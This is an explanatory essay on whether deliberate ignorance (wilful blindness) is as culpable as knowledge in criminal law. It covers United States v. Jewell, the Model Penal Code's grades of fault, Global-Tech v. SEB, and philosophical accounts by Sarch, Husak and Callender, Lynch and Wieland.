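# Whether Deliberate Ignorance Is as Culpable as Knowledge

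## What deliberate ignorance is and how criminal law treats it

A person is deliberately ignorant of a fact when he suspects that it is true and chooses not to take reasonable steps to find out. Lawyers also call this wilful blindness, willful ignorance or conscious avoidance. It raises a problem in criminal law because many offences require knowledge. Under United States federal law, for example, a courier with drugs in his suitcase is guilty of possessing them for distribution only if he possesses them knowingly, and a courier who has deliberately avoided learning what he is carrying can say, sometimes truthfully, that he did not know. Courts still allow juries to convict him. The reason they give most often is that a person who refuses to look deserves as much blame as one who knows. Scholars call this claim the equal-culpability thesis. Most of the cases and the debate about them come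 from the United States.

### The case of Charles Jewell

The leading American decision is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal court of appeals. Charles Jewell and a friend had driven a rented car from Los Angeles to Mexico. In a Tijuana bar, a stranger who gave only the name Ray offered to sell them marijuana. When they declined, he offered $100 to anyone who would drive a car back to Los Angeles. The friend refused and later testified, "It didn't sound right to me." Jewell accepted. Before leaving, he checked the glove box, under the front seat and the trunk, where he noticed what he later called "a void", but he looked no further. A secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat held 110 pounds of marijuana, worth $6,250. A drug enforcement agent testified that Jewell had admitted thinking there was "probably something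 wrong and something illegal in the vehicle", and that he had assumed the people at the border would find nothing because he had found nothing himself.

The government charged Jewell with knowingly importing and knowingly possessing the marijuana. He testified that he did not know it was there, and the defence asked the judge to tell the jurors that they could convict only if he knew. The judge refused and instead told them that they could convict even if Jewell was "not actually aware" of the marijuana, so long as the government proved beyond reasonable doubt that his ignorance was "solely and entirely a result of" a conscious purpose to disregard what was in the car and to avoid learning the truth. They convicted him. The verdict does not show whether the jurors thought he knew about the marijuana or thought he had deliberately avoided finding out, and the appeal judges thought the evidence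 would have supported either finding. The majority upheld the conviction, with four judges dissenting, partly on the ground that "deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable".

### Four grades of fault

The instruction matters because American criminal codes rank fault by seriousness. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute drew up and whose scheme many modern codes share, has four grades of fault. From most to least serious, they are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Suppose four couriers each carry a suitcase across a border, and each suitcase contains drugs.

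- Ann acts with purpose. She wants the drugs to reach a buyer, and a suitcase full of clothes would defeat the object of her trip.
- Bill acts with knowledge. He cares only about his fee and would as happily carry clothes, but he is practically certain that he is carrying drugs, and he is right.
- Carol is reckless. She thinks there is about a one-in-five chance of drugs, has no good reason for running the risk, and goes ahead. In the Code's terms she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
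- Dan is negligent. The possibility never crosses his mind, although it would have occurred to any reasonable person whom a stranger had offered that much money for so little work.

Simons, in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, compares two couriers much like Bill and Carol, one almost certain he is carrying drugs and the other putting the chance at twenty per cent. He observes that recklessness and knowledge differ mainly, perhaps only, in how much risk the person is aware of. Other things equal, the near-certain courier is more culpable, because he was willing to act despite a much higher risk of committing the crime. A jury that finds a defendant was only reckless, like Carol, must acquit him of an offence that requires knowledge. Ed, a courier who suspects drugs and will not open the case, has a state of mind somewhere between Bill's and Carol's.

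### The two-part definition

The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, gives the definition that most of the later argument assumes. Let *p* be the inculpatory fact, the one that makes the conduct criminal: here, that the suitcase contains drugs. A person is deliberately ignorant of *p* if

1. he suspects seriously enough that *p* is true, without being practically certain of it, and
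2. he deliberately fails to take steps, reasonably open to him, that would tell him more surely whether it is.

Each part rules out people whom few would want to treat as knowing wrongdoers. The dissenters in *Jewell* gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico. He may firmly intend to take it home without learning what is inside, but his state of mind is innocent unless he has some reason to suspect contraband. In their view, the trial judge's instruction would have covered him because it required a purpose to avoid the truth but not suspicion. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, fixes this by requiring jurors to find that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact. It also bars them from convicting a person who actually believed the opposite or was merely careless or foolish.

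Some philosophers think a person can be wilfully ignorant without suspecting anything. They would include a host who dislikes a guest with a seafood allergy, and whose dislike keeps him from ever wondering whether the salad dressing is safe. Sarch allows that this may be a fair use of the term in moral discussion, but he classes the host as negligent and doubts that mere negligence could ever deserve the same legal treatment as knowledge.

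The second part excludes people who meant to check but forgot, and people who had no reasonable way to check. Simons recounts that the defendant in the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Heredia* (2007) said she first suspected drugs in her car while driving on a highway, where she could not safely stop to look. If the jurors believed her, she took a risk by driving on but did not choose her ignorance in the relevant sense.

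The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. The French firm SEB had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no U.S. patent markings, and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patent but didn't tell him that it was a copy, and he missed SEB's patent. Pentalpha supplied its fryers to American sellers, and SEB sued it for inducing them to infringe, which requires knowledge that the sales infringe a patent. The Court held that wilful blindness could substitute for that knowledge if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Such a person, the justices wrote, "can almost be said to have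 actually known the critical facts".

Both conditions are stricter than Sarch's. He would count as deliberately ignorant a courier who put the chance of drugs at 30 or 40 per cent, which is hardly a high probability. He also requires only a failure to inquire, whereas the justices spoke of "active efforts". The difference is smaller in practice, because the conduct the justices found most telling was itself an omission, the decision not to inform the lawyer.

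### Why the deliberately ignorant person is at least reckless

Anyone who fits the definition and then goes ahead is at least reckless, provided nothing justifies running the risk. Ed meets the first part of the definition, so he is aware of a serious risk that he is carrying drugs, and he consciously disregards it when he sets off with the suitcase. A paid courier almost certainly has no justification for running that risk, though in other settings this could be in doubt.

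The thesis therefore has to explain why Ed is as culpable as Bill, and not just as culpable as Carol. Ed's confidence cannot explain it, because he is less sure than Bill. Simons quotes a "Comparative Confidence Principle" from Sarch's book, which holds that if two people commit the same criminal act and differ only in how confident they are of the inculpatory fact, the more confident one is more culpable. By that principle alone, Ed is less culpable than Bill, so for the thesis to hold, his refusal to open the case must add enough blame to make up the difference. Simons accordingly describes the doctrine as "recklessness plus" and compares it with the homicide rule under which a killing can be murder if the killer did not intend or know that anyone would die but showed extreme indifference to whether someone did.

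### The thesis as a comparison of two people

"Equally culpable" is vague unless we specify whom the deliberately ignorant defendant is being compared with. Sarch argues that it is not enough for the defendant to be as blameworthy as *someone* who could properly be found guilty of the knowing offence. In his example, a domineering boss bullies his secretary into doing things that she knows will help him commit fraud. The pressure falls just short of a legal defence, so she is guilty of aiding the fraud, but she deserves little blame. A slightly lazy accountant whose client turns out to be a fraudster could easily deserve as much blame. If matching the least culpable guilty person were enough, the accountant's laziness could substitute for knowledge and he too would be guilty of aiding fraud, which is absurd.

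Sarch instead compares the defendant with his own knowing counterpart. For any offence that requires knowledge of *p*, the comparison is between two people who both do what the offence prohibits. They and their acts are identical except that one knows *p* and the other is deliberately ignorant of it. The unrestricted equal-culpability thesis holds that, in every such pair, the deliberately ignorant person is at least as culpable for the act as the knowing one. Bill and Ed must therefore have the same fee, the same debts, the same drugs and the same indifference to the people who will use them. The match can never be quite perfect, since Ed, unlike Bill, has declined to look.

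The thesis covers every pair, so one convincing counterexample refutes it and leaves at most a version restricted to some cases. Sarch offers a possible counterexample, which Simons takes up. A drug manufacturer suspects that its product harms a small number of patients, but decides against a study because the delay would keep an immediate and substantial benefit from a much larger number. The decision may be wrong, but it is nearly right, and the manufacturer seems less to blame than one that sells the drug knowing that a few patients will suffer severe harm.

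Sarch begins his book with an example in which the motive is less respectable. The chief executive of a company called CarCo suspects that its cars emit more carbon dioxide than the law permits and that middle managers are doctoring the emissions tests to hide it. His advisers offer to run a large internal investigation. He declines, saying the money should go towards finishing the new corporate headquarters, and orders them never to raise the matter with him again or discuss it with any engineer or scientist who might know something. His suspicion is correct. He fits both parts of the definition, and his knowing counterpart is an executive who has seen the doctored results and spends the money on the headquarters anyway. An honest executive might conceivably have turned down the investigation because of its cost, but the order never to mention the subject saves no money and is hard to explain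 except by a wish not to know. Sarch writes that if prosecutors charged the executive with aiding the fraud, his ignorance would be no defence. He quotes the federal judge Jed Rakoff, who suggested that senior bankers may have done the same before the 2008 financial crisis, failing to inquire into growing signs of mortgage fraud because they did not want to hear the answer.

### From the English cases to the present

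English judges began to develop the doctrine around 1860 and had established it by the end of the century. In the United States, a federal trial judge told a New Jersey jury in 1882 that it was a "great misapprehension" to suppose that a man may close his eyes to every source of information and then plead that he saw nothing. In *Spurr v. United States* (1899), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a bank officer who certified a cheque without funds behind it acted wilfully if he purposely kept himself ignorant of the state of the account. Federal prosecutors relied on the idea in the following decades, in cases about hidden bankruptcy assets and illegal railway concessions. The Model Penal Code of 1962 included a version of it in its definition of knowledge, under which awareness of a "high probability" can be enough. *Jewell* followed in 1976, and the Ninth Circuit declined to overrule it in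 *Heredia*. By 2011, when the Supreme Court decided *Global-Tech*, every federal court of appeals supported the doctrine, with the possible exception of the D.C. Circuit. Simons lists prosecutions for firearms smuggling, health care fraud, identity theft, money laundering, tax evasion, environmental crimes and failure to pay child support, and expects *Global-Tech* to encourage more.

### What remains in dispute

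Agreement among judges has not settled whether deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. Most federal courts in effect accept the unrestricted thesis that it always is, since they require only the two basic elements, while some also require that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence. Scholars also disagree about what the refusal to look adds. Sarch holds that a person is culpable to the extent that his act shows insufficient regard for others' legally protected interests, and he thinks that only some deliberately ignorant people show as little regard as people who do the same thing knowingly. Simons puts more weight on the reason for not checking. He finds the doctrine justifiable in principle but so troublesome in practice that courts should narrow it sharply, or suspend it until research shows that it can be applied accurately and fairly.

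Others doubt that equal blame, even if proved, would justify a conviction. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, argue that courts hold some of these defendants liable without the mental state the statute requires, and that comparing their culpability with that of knowing offenders does not justify doing so. Anthony Kennedy argued similarly in both leading cases, dissenting in *Jewell* as a circuit judge and in *Global-Tech* as a justice. He said that where a legislature has required knowledge, judges may not substitute another mental state because they think it equally bad. That objection loses its force if deliberate ignorance is already a kind of knowledge, as the majority in *Jewell* also maintained.

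## Whether deliberate ignorance is a form of knowledge

If Ed, the courier who suspects drugs and will not open the case, already knows what he is carrying, he meets the statute's requirement just as Bill does, and nobody needs the equal-culpability thesis to convict him. Husak and Callender call this the "actual knowledge" account of deliberate ignorance. On their "substitute for knowledge" account, Ed does not know what is in the case, but there is some reason for the law to treat him as though he did, which only defenders of this account have to explain.

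Lawyers often slide from one account to the other. They say that a wilfully blind defendant is "deemed" to know, which fits both. In his 1961 treatise, Glanville Williams, the English scholar whose definition the justices cited in *Global-Tech*, called wilful blindness an exception to the requirement of actual knowledge. In a 1983 textbook he called it part of what knowledge means as a matter of common sense. Husak and Callender point out that he did not mention the change. They also quote Andrew Ashworth, another English criminal lawyer, who conceded that the wilfully blind person does not strictly know but said that he is virtually certain. Ashworth concluded from this that the law may treat the person's state as actual knowledge, an inference Husak and Callender find mysterious.

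### What a person can know without looking

Until the 1960s most philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something if it is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who reason carefully from good evidence to a belief that is true only by coincidence, and most readers agreed that such people do not have knowledge. Many philosophers have since required that the belief also come from a reliable source. Husak and Callender think this requirement should not apply in criminal court. In their example, a man with an unreliable hearing aid happens to hear, correctly, that someone has put heroin in his suitcase. A strict philosopher might deny that he knows about the heroin, but the fault in his hearing aid has nothing to do with how much blame he deserves. They therefore return to the older definition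 and judge a person's justification by the evidence he himself has. Simons notes that it is unclear whether criminal law requires such evidence or only a true belief.

By the older standard, many people whom courts call wilfully blind do know. A courier often avoids looking because of the same facts that let him know what he would find. If he overhears the men who hired him talking about the drugs, he has good evidence of what is in the case and a strong reason to leave it shut. Opening it might not add much, since he would only see white powder in a plastic bag, and nobody would insist on a laboratory test before accepting that he knew. Husak and Callender say that requiring a look inside favours sight over other ways of learning things, a criticism for which they cite Anthony Kennedy's dissent in *Jewell*.

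A courier who is practically certain in this way is in the same position as Bill. Sarch's definition of deliberate ignorance excludes him because it covers only people who are less than practically certain. The two accounts disagree about everyone else. Some of these people only suspect that they are carrying drugs, which is not yet believing it. Others correctly believe it, but their evidence is too weak for knowledge.

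### The Model Penal Code's definition

The Model Penal Code tries to define knowledge broadly enough to cover such people. Under section 2.02(7), a person counts as knowing a fact if he is "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless he "actually believes that it ...". The official commentary explains that the provision deals with wilful blindness. If the definition succeeded, Ed would be as culpable as a knowing courier simply because he would be one.

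Husak and Callender test the definition with a story about two American tourists. A foreigner offers either of them $100 to deliver a suitcase to a contact in America. When they ask what is in it, he replies, "You have no need to know," and they refuse, fearing that the errand is illegal. He then offers them $100 each to deliver one suitcase each, and assures them that one of the two is empty but will not say which. They accept, and customs officers find drugs in one of the cases. The tourist who carried it thought the chance that his case held drugs was at most even, which is hardly a high probability. Yet if he would have been wilfully ignorant in accepting the first offer, Husak and Callender see no reason for the empty case to change the verdict. With three tourists and two empty cases, each would put the chance at no more than one in three and would believe that he was not carrying drugs,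 so the Code's exception would protect him as well. Husak and Callender still count all three as wilfully ignorant, because each has good reason to be suspicious.

Husak and Callender draw the same lesson from Kennedy's example of the child with the gift-wrapped package. Kennedy thought the child wholly innocent unless he was aware of a high probability that the package contained drugs. They reply that the child is innocent because he suspects nothing. A person's culpability decreases with his suspicion and reaches zero only when he has no suspicion at all.

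The example of the tourists does not commit anyone to a doctrine that broad. Husak and Callender hold that "wilful ignorance" is a lawyers' invention with no settled ordinary meaning, so they choose the definition that best serves the courts' purpose in cases like *Jewell*. Someone who wants a narrower doctrine can exclude the three tourists, but cannot easily say that a man who puts the chance at one in three *knows* that he has drugs in his suitcase.

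Sarch makes a similar objection using numerical probabilities. Section 2.02(7) does not cover the deliberately ignorant courier who puts the chance of drugs at only 30 or 40 per cent. Sarch also objects that the section covers too much. It would treat a courier as knowing if he put the chance at 60 per cent, had no feasible way of checking, and made no effort to stay ignorant, although he would be merely reckless. If 60 per cent is not a "high" probability, the example works as well at 80.

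Whether the second case is a fair objection depends on how one reads section 2.02(7) of the Code. Its wording does not require that the person have avoided the truth, which is one reason Simons thinks it misleading to call it the Code's version of the wilful blindness doctrine. In a 1993 *Yale Law Journal* article, Jonathan Marcus took it as a general definition and proposed that courts apply it to everyone. Husak and Callender conclude that the drafters meant it only for the wilfully ignorant, because the Code's ordinary definition of knowledge would be pointless if the broader one applied across the board. On their reading, the section does not cover Sarch's reckless courier. But their reading also implies that two people with exactly the same confidence can differ in what they know merely because one of them refused to check, and that implication needs a defence.

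On the general reading, any threshold causes trouble. One high enough to resemble knowledge excludes the tourists and the courier at 30 or 40 per cent. Lowering it to include them also starts to bring in ordinary reckless people. Carol, who put the chance at one in five, is not far below a tourist with one chance in three. Under the section, only confidence counts, but Ed differs from Carol because he refused to open the case.

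### How high is a high probability?

Jurors face a more practical difficulty, because hardly any court tells them what "high probability" means. Simons asks whether it means 20 per cent, 40 per cent, more than half or close to certainty. He infers that the Code's drafters had in mind more than half, and perhaps considerably more. Under the Code a person can be reckless if he is aware of a "substantial" risk, so a "high" probability ought to be greater than that. The commentary also describes an Ohio law, which required only that a fact be "probable", as more expansive than the Code's rule. Simons doubts that most judges who use the phrase realise this. The few explanations courts offer don't help much. One federal appeals court spoke of facts that put the defendant on notice that criminal activity was "probably afoot". Two juries could therefore agree on how suspicious a courier was and still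 return opposite verdicts.

Simons thinks the exception for a person who believes the contrary is even harder to defend. In his example, Ben thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that his package contains drugs and chooses not to find out. The exception would protect Ben if he nevertheless believed that the package contained no drugs. Simons says that holding both beliefs "borders on incoherence", though he allows that some philosophers think a person's beliefs can differ from his estimate of the odds.

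If a "high" probability can be less than half, the exception makes sense but produces odd results. Jen and Ken each put the chance that their package contains drugs at 40 per cent, and each chooses not to check. Jen believes her package is clean, while Ken has formed no belief either way, so Ken is guilty and Jen is not. Simons asks whether it makes sense to punish only one of them. One might answer that Ken must believe his package is clean, since he thinks it probably is. But then the exception would protect everyone who put the chance below half, and Simons doubts that the courts that recite it intend it to be so broad.

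### Why refusing a test adds no knowledge

Husak and Callender's main argument against the actual-knowledge account uses a case in which Smith has found a gem that looks and feels to him like a diamond. He has asked his friends, and most agree. He knows no way to settle the matter without a jeweller, and none is available. The gem is a diamond, so his belief is true, but his evidence is too weak for him to know it.

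Jones has the same belief about the gem as Smith, based on the same evidence and reasons. Unlike Smith, he knows of a simple, reliable test, since in the story only diamonds scratch rubies, and he has a ruby at hand. He does not try the test because he does not want to know the answer.

If knowledge consists of truth, belief and sufficient evidence, then Smith and Jones are alike in every respect that matters to whether they know. Smith does not know, so neither does Jones. Jones could easily have found out, but he would not have needed the test if he already knew. Likewise, Ed could learn what is in the case by opening it, but it does not follow that he knows while it is shut.

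A defender of the actual-knowledge account might reply that people who refuse an easy test are usually surer than they admit. That may be true, but it changes the example, in which the two men are equally confident. If Jones were surer than Smith because he had better evidence, that evidence would give him knowledge whether or not he tested the ruby, and his refusal would be a sign of that knowledge.

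Husak and Callender also argue that the instruction in *Jewell*, read literally, describes how a defendant came to be ignorant, and that a person who is ignorant for a bad reason is still ignorant. They are not persuaded by Williams's remark, which the Supreme Court later borrowed in *Global-Tech*, that the wilfully blind defendant can "almost" be said to have known. They answer that a person who almost knows is reckless. Sarch reports that most courts and scholars now agree that deliberate ignorance, in the sense used here, is not knowledge.

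When a defendant did not know, deliberate ignorance can only substitute for knowledge, and that substitution must be shown to be fair. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* describes *Global-Tech* as the first case in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that proof of wilful blindness can stand in for actual knowledge.

English law similarly treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and Child (2021), in *Knowledge by any other name*, cites *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986) as the leading authority. He points out that recklessness and knowledge are closer together in the Model Penal Code than in the law of England and Wales, so an argument that bridges the gap may convince fewer English readers than American ones. He also objects to calling deliberate ignorance knowledge. Someone who avoids deciding whether to break the law may be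 as blameworthy as someone who knowingly breaks it, but a conviction for acting knowingly misdescribes what he did.

### Deliberate ignorance as evidence of knowledge

A third view drops both accounts and treats a refusal to look only as evidence that the defendant knew. Gilchrist, in *Willful Blindness as Mere Evidence* (2021), argues that courts could keep most of the doctrine this way and avoid the charge that they are rewriting statutes, since jurors would still have to find the knowledge that the legislature required.

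A courier who thought drugs unlikely would usually gain by opening the case, because he would probably see clothes and could travel without worrying. The surer he is of finding drugs, the less he has to learn by looking and the more he has to lose, since he could no longer truthfully deny having seen them. His refusal therefore gives jurors some reason to think that he was close to certain, although it gives him no new evidence about the suitcase. The refusal is not conclusive, because a man who thought the chances were even might also prefer not to look. Jurors would have to weigh it together with the fee, the stranger and whatever he said when the police stopped him. The idea goes back at least to an 1887 California case, cited by Husak and Callender, in which wilful ignorance served as proof of actual knowledge.

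Kennedy took a similar position as the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*. *Willful Blindness and Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (Blackman 2011) quotes his statement that "Willful blindness is not knowledge." He saw no need for the doctrine, because the facts that show wilful blindness are often also good evidence of actual knowledge. He added that the law often allows a judgment of probability to count as knowledge. He therefore would not have required certainty, and jurors could convict many people like Jewell by finding that they knew, without relying on wilful blindness.

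*More on Willful Blindness* (2021), a post on the legal blog Federal Tax Crimes, describes what a judge would tell the jury under this approach. Jurors may use evidence of wilful blindness to infer knowledge beyond reasonable doubt, but never to convict a defendant who they think did not know. The post also suggests that defence lawyers ask for special findings on whether the jurors convicted because the defendant knew or because he had avoided knowing. Such a finding would have settled that question in *Jewell*, where the verdict left it open.

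Courts already use the language of inference, but often without requiring jurors to infer actual knowledge. Simons cites *Hawkins v. State*, a 2019 Georgia appeal in which the trial judge had told jurors that they could "infer" knowledge from wilful blindness. The appeal judges approved the instruction as allowing but not requiring that inference. They then said that a finding of deliberate indifference could itself satisfy the requirement of knowledge, which would let a jury convict a defendant it believed to be ignorant.

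A drawback of the evidence-only view is that if Ed truthfully says he thought the chances were about even and did not want to find out, jurors who believe him would have to acquit him of the knowing offence. The majority in *Jewell* rejected a strict reading of "knowingly" because it would make deliberate ignorance a defence, and the evidence-only view also makes it a defence whenever the ignorance is real. Jurors who thought Ed deserved conviction anyway might be tempted to call his suspicion knowledge, and without special findings nobody would be able to tell.

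Fewer people would be acquitted under Kennedy's looser idea of knowledge, but it brings back the question of how high a probability is enough. Whether courts could keep most of the doctrine also depends on how many of the defendants they now convict under it actually know. Husak and Callender believe that many do, but they give no count. The change would free hardly anyone if nearly every courier who refuses to look is practically certain, but many more would escape conviction if people can easily suspect something without becoming sure of it.

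## How a person can avoid knowing what he already suspects

Ed leaves the suitcase shut so that he will not learn what is in it. To do that on purpose, he must already suspect something, since a courier who assumed he was carrying clothes would have nothing to avoid. But the stronger his suspicion, the closer he is to knowing, and if he is sure about the drugs, he differs from Bill only in not having opened the suitcase. The weaker his suspicion, the less his failure to look seems like a choice, until he is no different from Dan, to whom the possibility never occurred. A sceptic could conclude that deliberate ignorance is always either not ignorance or not deliberate.

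Wieland (2016) presents this as a dilemma in *Willful Ignorance*. If a person is wholly unaware that he is avoiding information, he hardly seems to be avoiding it wilfully. But if he is aware of it, he already knows there is a serious risk that the unwelcome fact is true, so it is unclear whether he is ignorant.

### What is left to avoid

The philosopher Kevin Lynch answers that suspicion lies between knowing something and having no idea of it. His main example in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception* is Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer wrote in his memoirs that his friend Karl Hanke had warned him never to accept an invitation to inspect a concentration camp, probably Auschwitz. He did not ask Hanke, Himmler or Hitler about it, "for I did not want to know what was happening there". Whether he knew so little is disputed, but Lynch takes him at his word for the sake of argument.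 Speer could tell from the warning that something awful was going on, but Hanke might have said the same after seeing only the prisoners' living conditions. Speer could therefore suspect mass murder without knowing of it.

Lynch thinks that deliberate ignorance requires suspicion, and that no stronger or weaker attitude will do. If Speer had correctly believed that the camps were killing their inmates, we would hesitate to call him ignorant, even if his evidence was too thin for knowledge. If he had felt confident that they were not, he would have thought he already had the truth, so he could not have been avoiding it. To avoid finding out whether something is true, a person must not know, must realise that he does not know, and must deliberately stay ignorant.

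On this account, Ed avoids the answer to a question, which he can do without knowing the answer. He only needs to see that the question is open and that unlocking the case would settle it. Lynch gives another example, Burke, whose symptoms could come from a harmless condition or an incurable and mostly fatal one. Burke stays away from the doctor because, if he has the fatal disease, he would rather not know. He would stay away for the same reason if the harmless condition had caused his symptoms, so his behaviour is not a sign that he secretly knows the answer.

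Sarch's definition gives a similar result through degrees of confidence, since anyone who is less than practically certain can still avoid becoming so. It doesn't need a line between suspicion and belief, and it covers people whom Lynch would probably exclude, such as a courier who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he is carrying drugs, and so presumably believes that he is. Wieland also accepts wilful ignorance at that level. He imagines a shopper who knows that 90 per cent of a company's products are made in slavery-like conditions, and who buys one without finding out about that particular item. He calls this wilful ignorance, and says the same if the figure is 10 per cent. But the closer a person is to certainty, the less ignorance he preserves by refusing to look, and the harder it is to believe that he wants to stay ignorant.

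He may instead want to avoid proof that he knew. Lynch describes a boss who presses his subordinates for results, on the unspoken understanding that he is not to hear about it if they have to break the law. The boss may not care whether they break it, but he wants to be able to deny that he knew, so he has to avoid any conversation or memo that a prosecutor could later use as evidence. That motive doesn't show that he is ignorant, because a person can also avoid leaving a record of something he already knows.

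Judges have sometimes confused avoiding knowledge with pretending not to have it. In *United States v. Roberto Macias*, an opinion for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, Posner (2015) recalls a drug trafficker named Diaz, who sometimes stayed away from the delivery and sometimes pretended to be busy under the bonnet of his car, so that he could deny knowing about the transaction. The court had called this a good example of a case for an instruction on deliberate ignorance. But a trafficker who arranges to be looking at his engine while the drugs change hands very probably knows about the exchange.

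### Why it is not self-deception

Many writers treat deliberate ignorance as a kind of self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) minimally describes a self-deceiver as someone who, from some motive, seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite the evidence against it. Ed is not deceiving himself by that description, because he has no false belief. He thinks there may be drugs in the case, which is true and is just what his evidence supports.

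According to Lynch, a self-deceiver has already met the unwelcome evidence and has to explain it away, whereas a deliberately ignorant person avoids evidence he suspects exists. Speer would have moved from deliberate ignorance to self-deception if he had told himself that Hanke was easily shocked, or must have seen an isolated incident, and so concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

Self-deception is harder to distinguish from deliberate ignorance when the self-deceiver does not reach a false belief. Lynch accepts that a person is also self-deceived if his evidence should make him certain but his biased reasoning leaves him only suspicious. A courier who had seen packets of white powder and talked himself down to "there may be something odd in there" would report the same level of suspicion as Ed. One would have to ask what each had seen to tell them apart.

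Some philosophers hold instead that self-deceivers know the truth and keep it out of mind. If Ed were like this, the law would not need a substitute for knowledge, because he would actually know. Lynch sees no reason to think Ed secretly knows, because Ed's suspicion and his wish not to know are enough to explain why he leaves the case shut.

Lynch also thinks that deliberate ignorance is generally more culpable than self-deception. Ed intends to stay ignorant and can be fully aware that he is doing so. Most philosophers think people do not usually deceive themselves intentionally, and a self-deceiver who became fully aware that his belief was unwarranted would lose it. Lynch suggests that the self-deceiver's fault may be closer to negligence, a failure to guard against his own wishes, though he says that defending this properly would require a theory of how self-deception comes about. He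 also allows that deceiving oneself about something very serious may be worse than choosing to remain ignorant of something less serious.

His ranking would help justify the Ninth Circuit's exception for defendants who actually believed the opposite. Under that exception, a courier who had persuaded himself, against good evidence, that he was carrying clothes would go free, while Ed, who reasoned more honestly, could go to prison. That result looks odd unless the self-deceived courier is less to blame. But if he persuaded himself because he wanted the fee and cared nothing for the people who would use the drugs, it is not obvious that he deserves better treatment than Ed.

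### Ignorance without suspicion

Wieland rejects the assumption that a deliberately ignorant person must suspect anything. On his account, a person is wilfully ignorant if he could and should have considered a fact that shows his own or someone else's conduct to be wrong, but failed to because considering it would be inconvenient. He need not notice that the inconvenience caused the failure. Wieland's examples include slaveholders in the ancient world who never suspected that their slaves were suffering, and shoppers today who never wonder who made their cheap clothes.

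Wieland bases his argument on a comparison between two shoppers. One cares about working conditions and so tends to be suspicious of what she buys, while the other does not care and suspects nothing. Both could find out about the conditions equally easily. If wilful ignorance required suspicion, only the shopper who cares could be wilfully ignorant, which Wieland finds counterintuitive.

The result is less strange if calling someone wilfully ignorant does not imply that she is worse than someone who is not. The concerned shopper saw a question and decided not to pursue it, while the unconcerned one never reached that decision, perhaps because of a worse fault. Lynch doubts that even a suspicious shopper is always wilfully ignorant. In his example, a man buying a toothbrush wonders whether its makers belong to "a nasty corporation" and does not look them up. Checking one company would be easy,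 but the same duty would apply to almost everything he buys, and that may be too much to ask.

Wieland's account depends heavily on the causal link. Suppose someone rings you every day with unwelcome news about your conduct, and you never answer because you dislike telephone calls. Wieland says that you are wilfully ignorant only if you do not answer because the news is unwelcome. He does not analyse the link further, and it would be hard to establish if even you were unaware of it. He also concedes that ignorance of this kind may not be intended. He calls it wilful because it comes from the person's will rather than an outside obstacle, which is a looser sense of the word than Lynch's.

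The choice of sense matters a great deal in criminal law. Sarch's host, who never wonders about the salad dressing, fits Wieland's account well enough, but Sarch considers him merely negligent because he is aware of no risk. But in later chapters of *Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch argues that some motivated failures to notice a risk should count as recklessness, one grade above negligence.

### Refusing to ask and not being curious

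A man who stifles a question and a man to whom it never occurs both do nothing, so their conduct does not distinguish them. The Seventh Circuit has struggled with this problem for decades in disputes over the "ostrich instruction", which tells jurors that they may treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge.

In *United States v. Carrillo* (2006), a defendant named Miranda had driven a Cadillac full of drugs from Mexico into the United States. According to the opinion on Justia, she said that her co-defendant Carrillo had paid for her flight and given her the car, and that she thought he did so because he was romantically interested in her. The prosecutor argued that jurors should be able to infer knowledge where "a reasonable person would have asked questions". Her lawyer objected that the jury instruction did not depend on what a reasonable person would do. The judge gave it anyway,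 and the Seventh Circuit upheld her conviction.

The *Carrillo* court divided the evidence of avoidance into overt physical acts and "purely psychological avoidance", which it described as cutting off one's normal curiosity by an effort of will. It also warned that proof of negligence is not enough. Evidence that a reasonable person would have been strongly suspicious does not show that this defendant was deliberately ignorant.

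Posner had used the phrase about curiosity in an earlier opinion, but in *Macias* he said that it "sounds like judge playing psychologist". Roberto Macias, who had been convicted of smuggling immigrants, agreed to move money to Mexico for what turned out to be a drug cartel. He testified that his recruiter had told him the money came from smuggling people. An expert witness said the sums were far too large for that. The jury convicted Macias of conspiring to distribute cocaine, and he was sentenced to 25 years. The trial judge had told jurors they could find that Macias knew he was moving drug money if he strongly suspected it and "deliberately avoided the truth", but not if he merely "failed to make an effort to discover the truth". Posner thought these two clauses were in tension.

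Posner gave examples of evasive action. A landlord who suspects that his tenants are a drug gang might take a long detour to avoid passing the house, or Macias might have cut off a talkative cartel member with "I don't want to know." No evidence showed that Macias had done anything like this. Posner allowed that failing to ask can be unnatural, "a ducking of responsibility, a violation of duty", and may then amount to evasive action. But Macias only moved money and had no need or duty to know where it came from. The court ordered a new trial on the conspiracy charge.

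Nikolay Tantchev, a Chicago haulier, arranged shipping containers for customers sending goods to Mongolia and filled in the customs forms from what they told him. One container, declared as holding a Honda, held a stolen BMW. Two more, declared as holding mining machinery, held a stolen Mercedes and two stolen Lexuses. Tantchev said he never looked inside because he did not want to be liable for damaged goods. Manion (2019), in *United States of America v. Nikolay Tantchev and Batmagnai Chogsom*, called the evidence "very close" and the line between avoidance and indifference "already thin". Avoidance is criminal but indifference is not, and the law does not require every defendant to be curious. The conviction stood because appeal judges defer to the trial judge in close cases, and because Tantchev had testified that he was very careful about safety in his ordinary trucking business. Jurors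 could infer from this that he had deliberately avoided checking these containers with his usual care.

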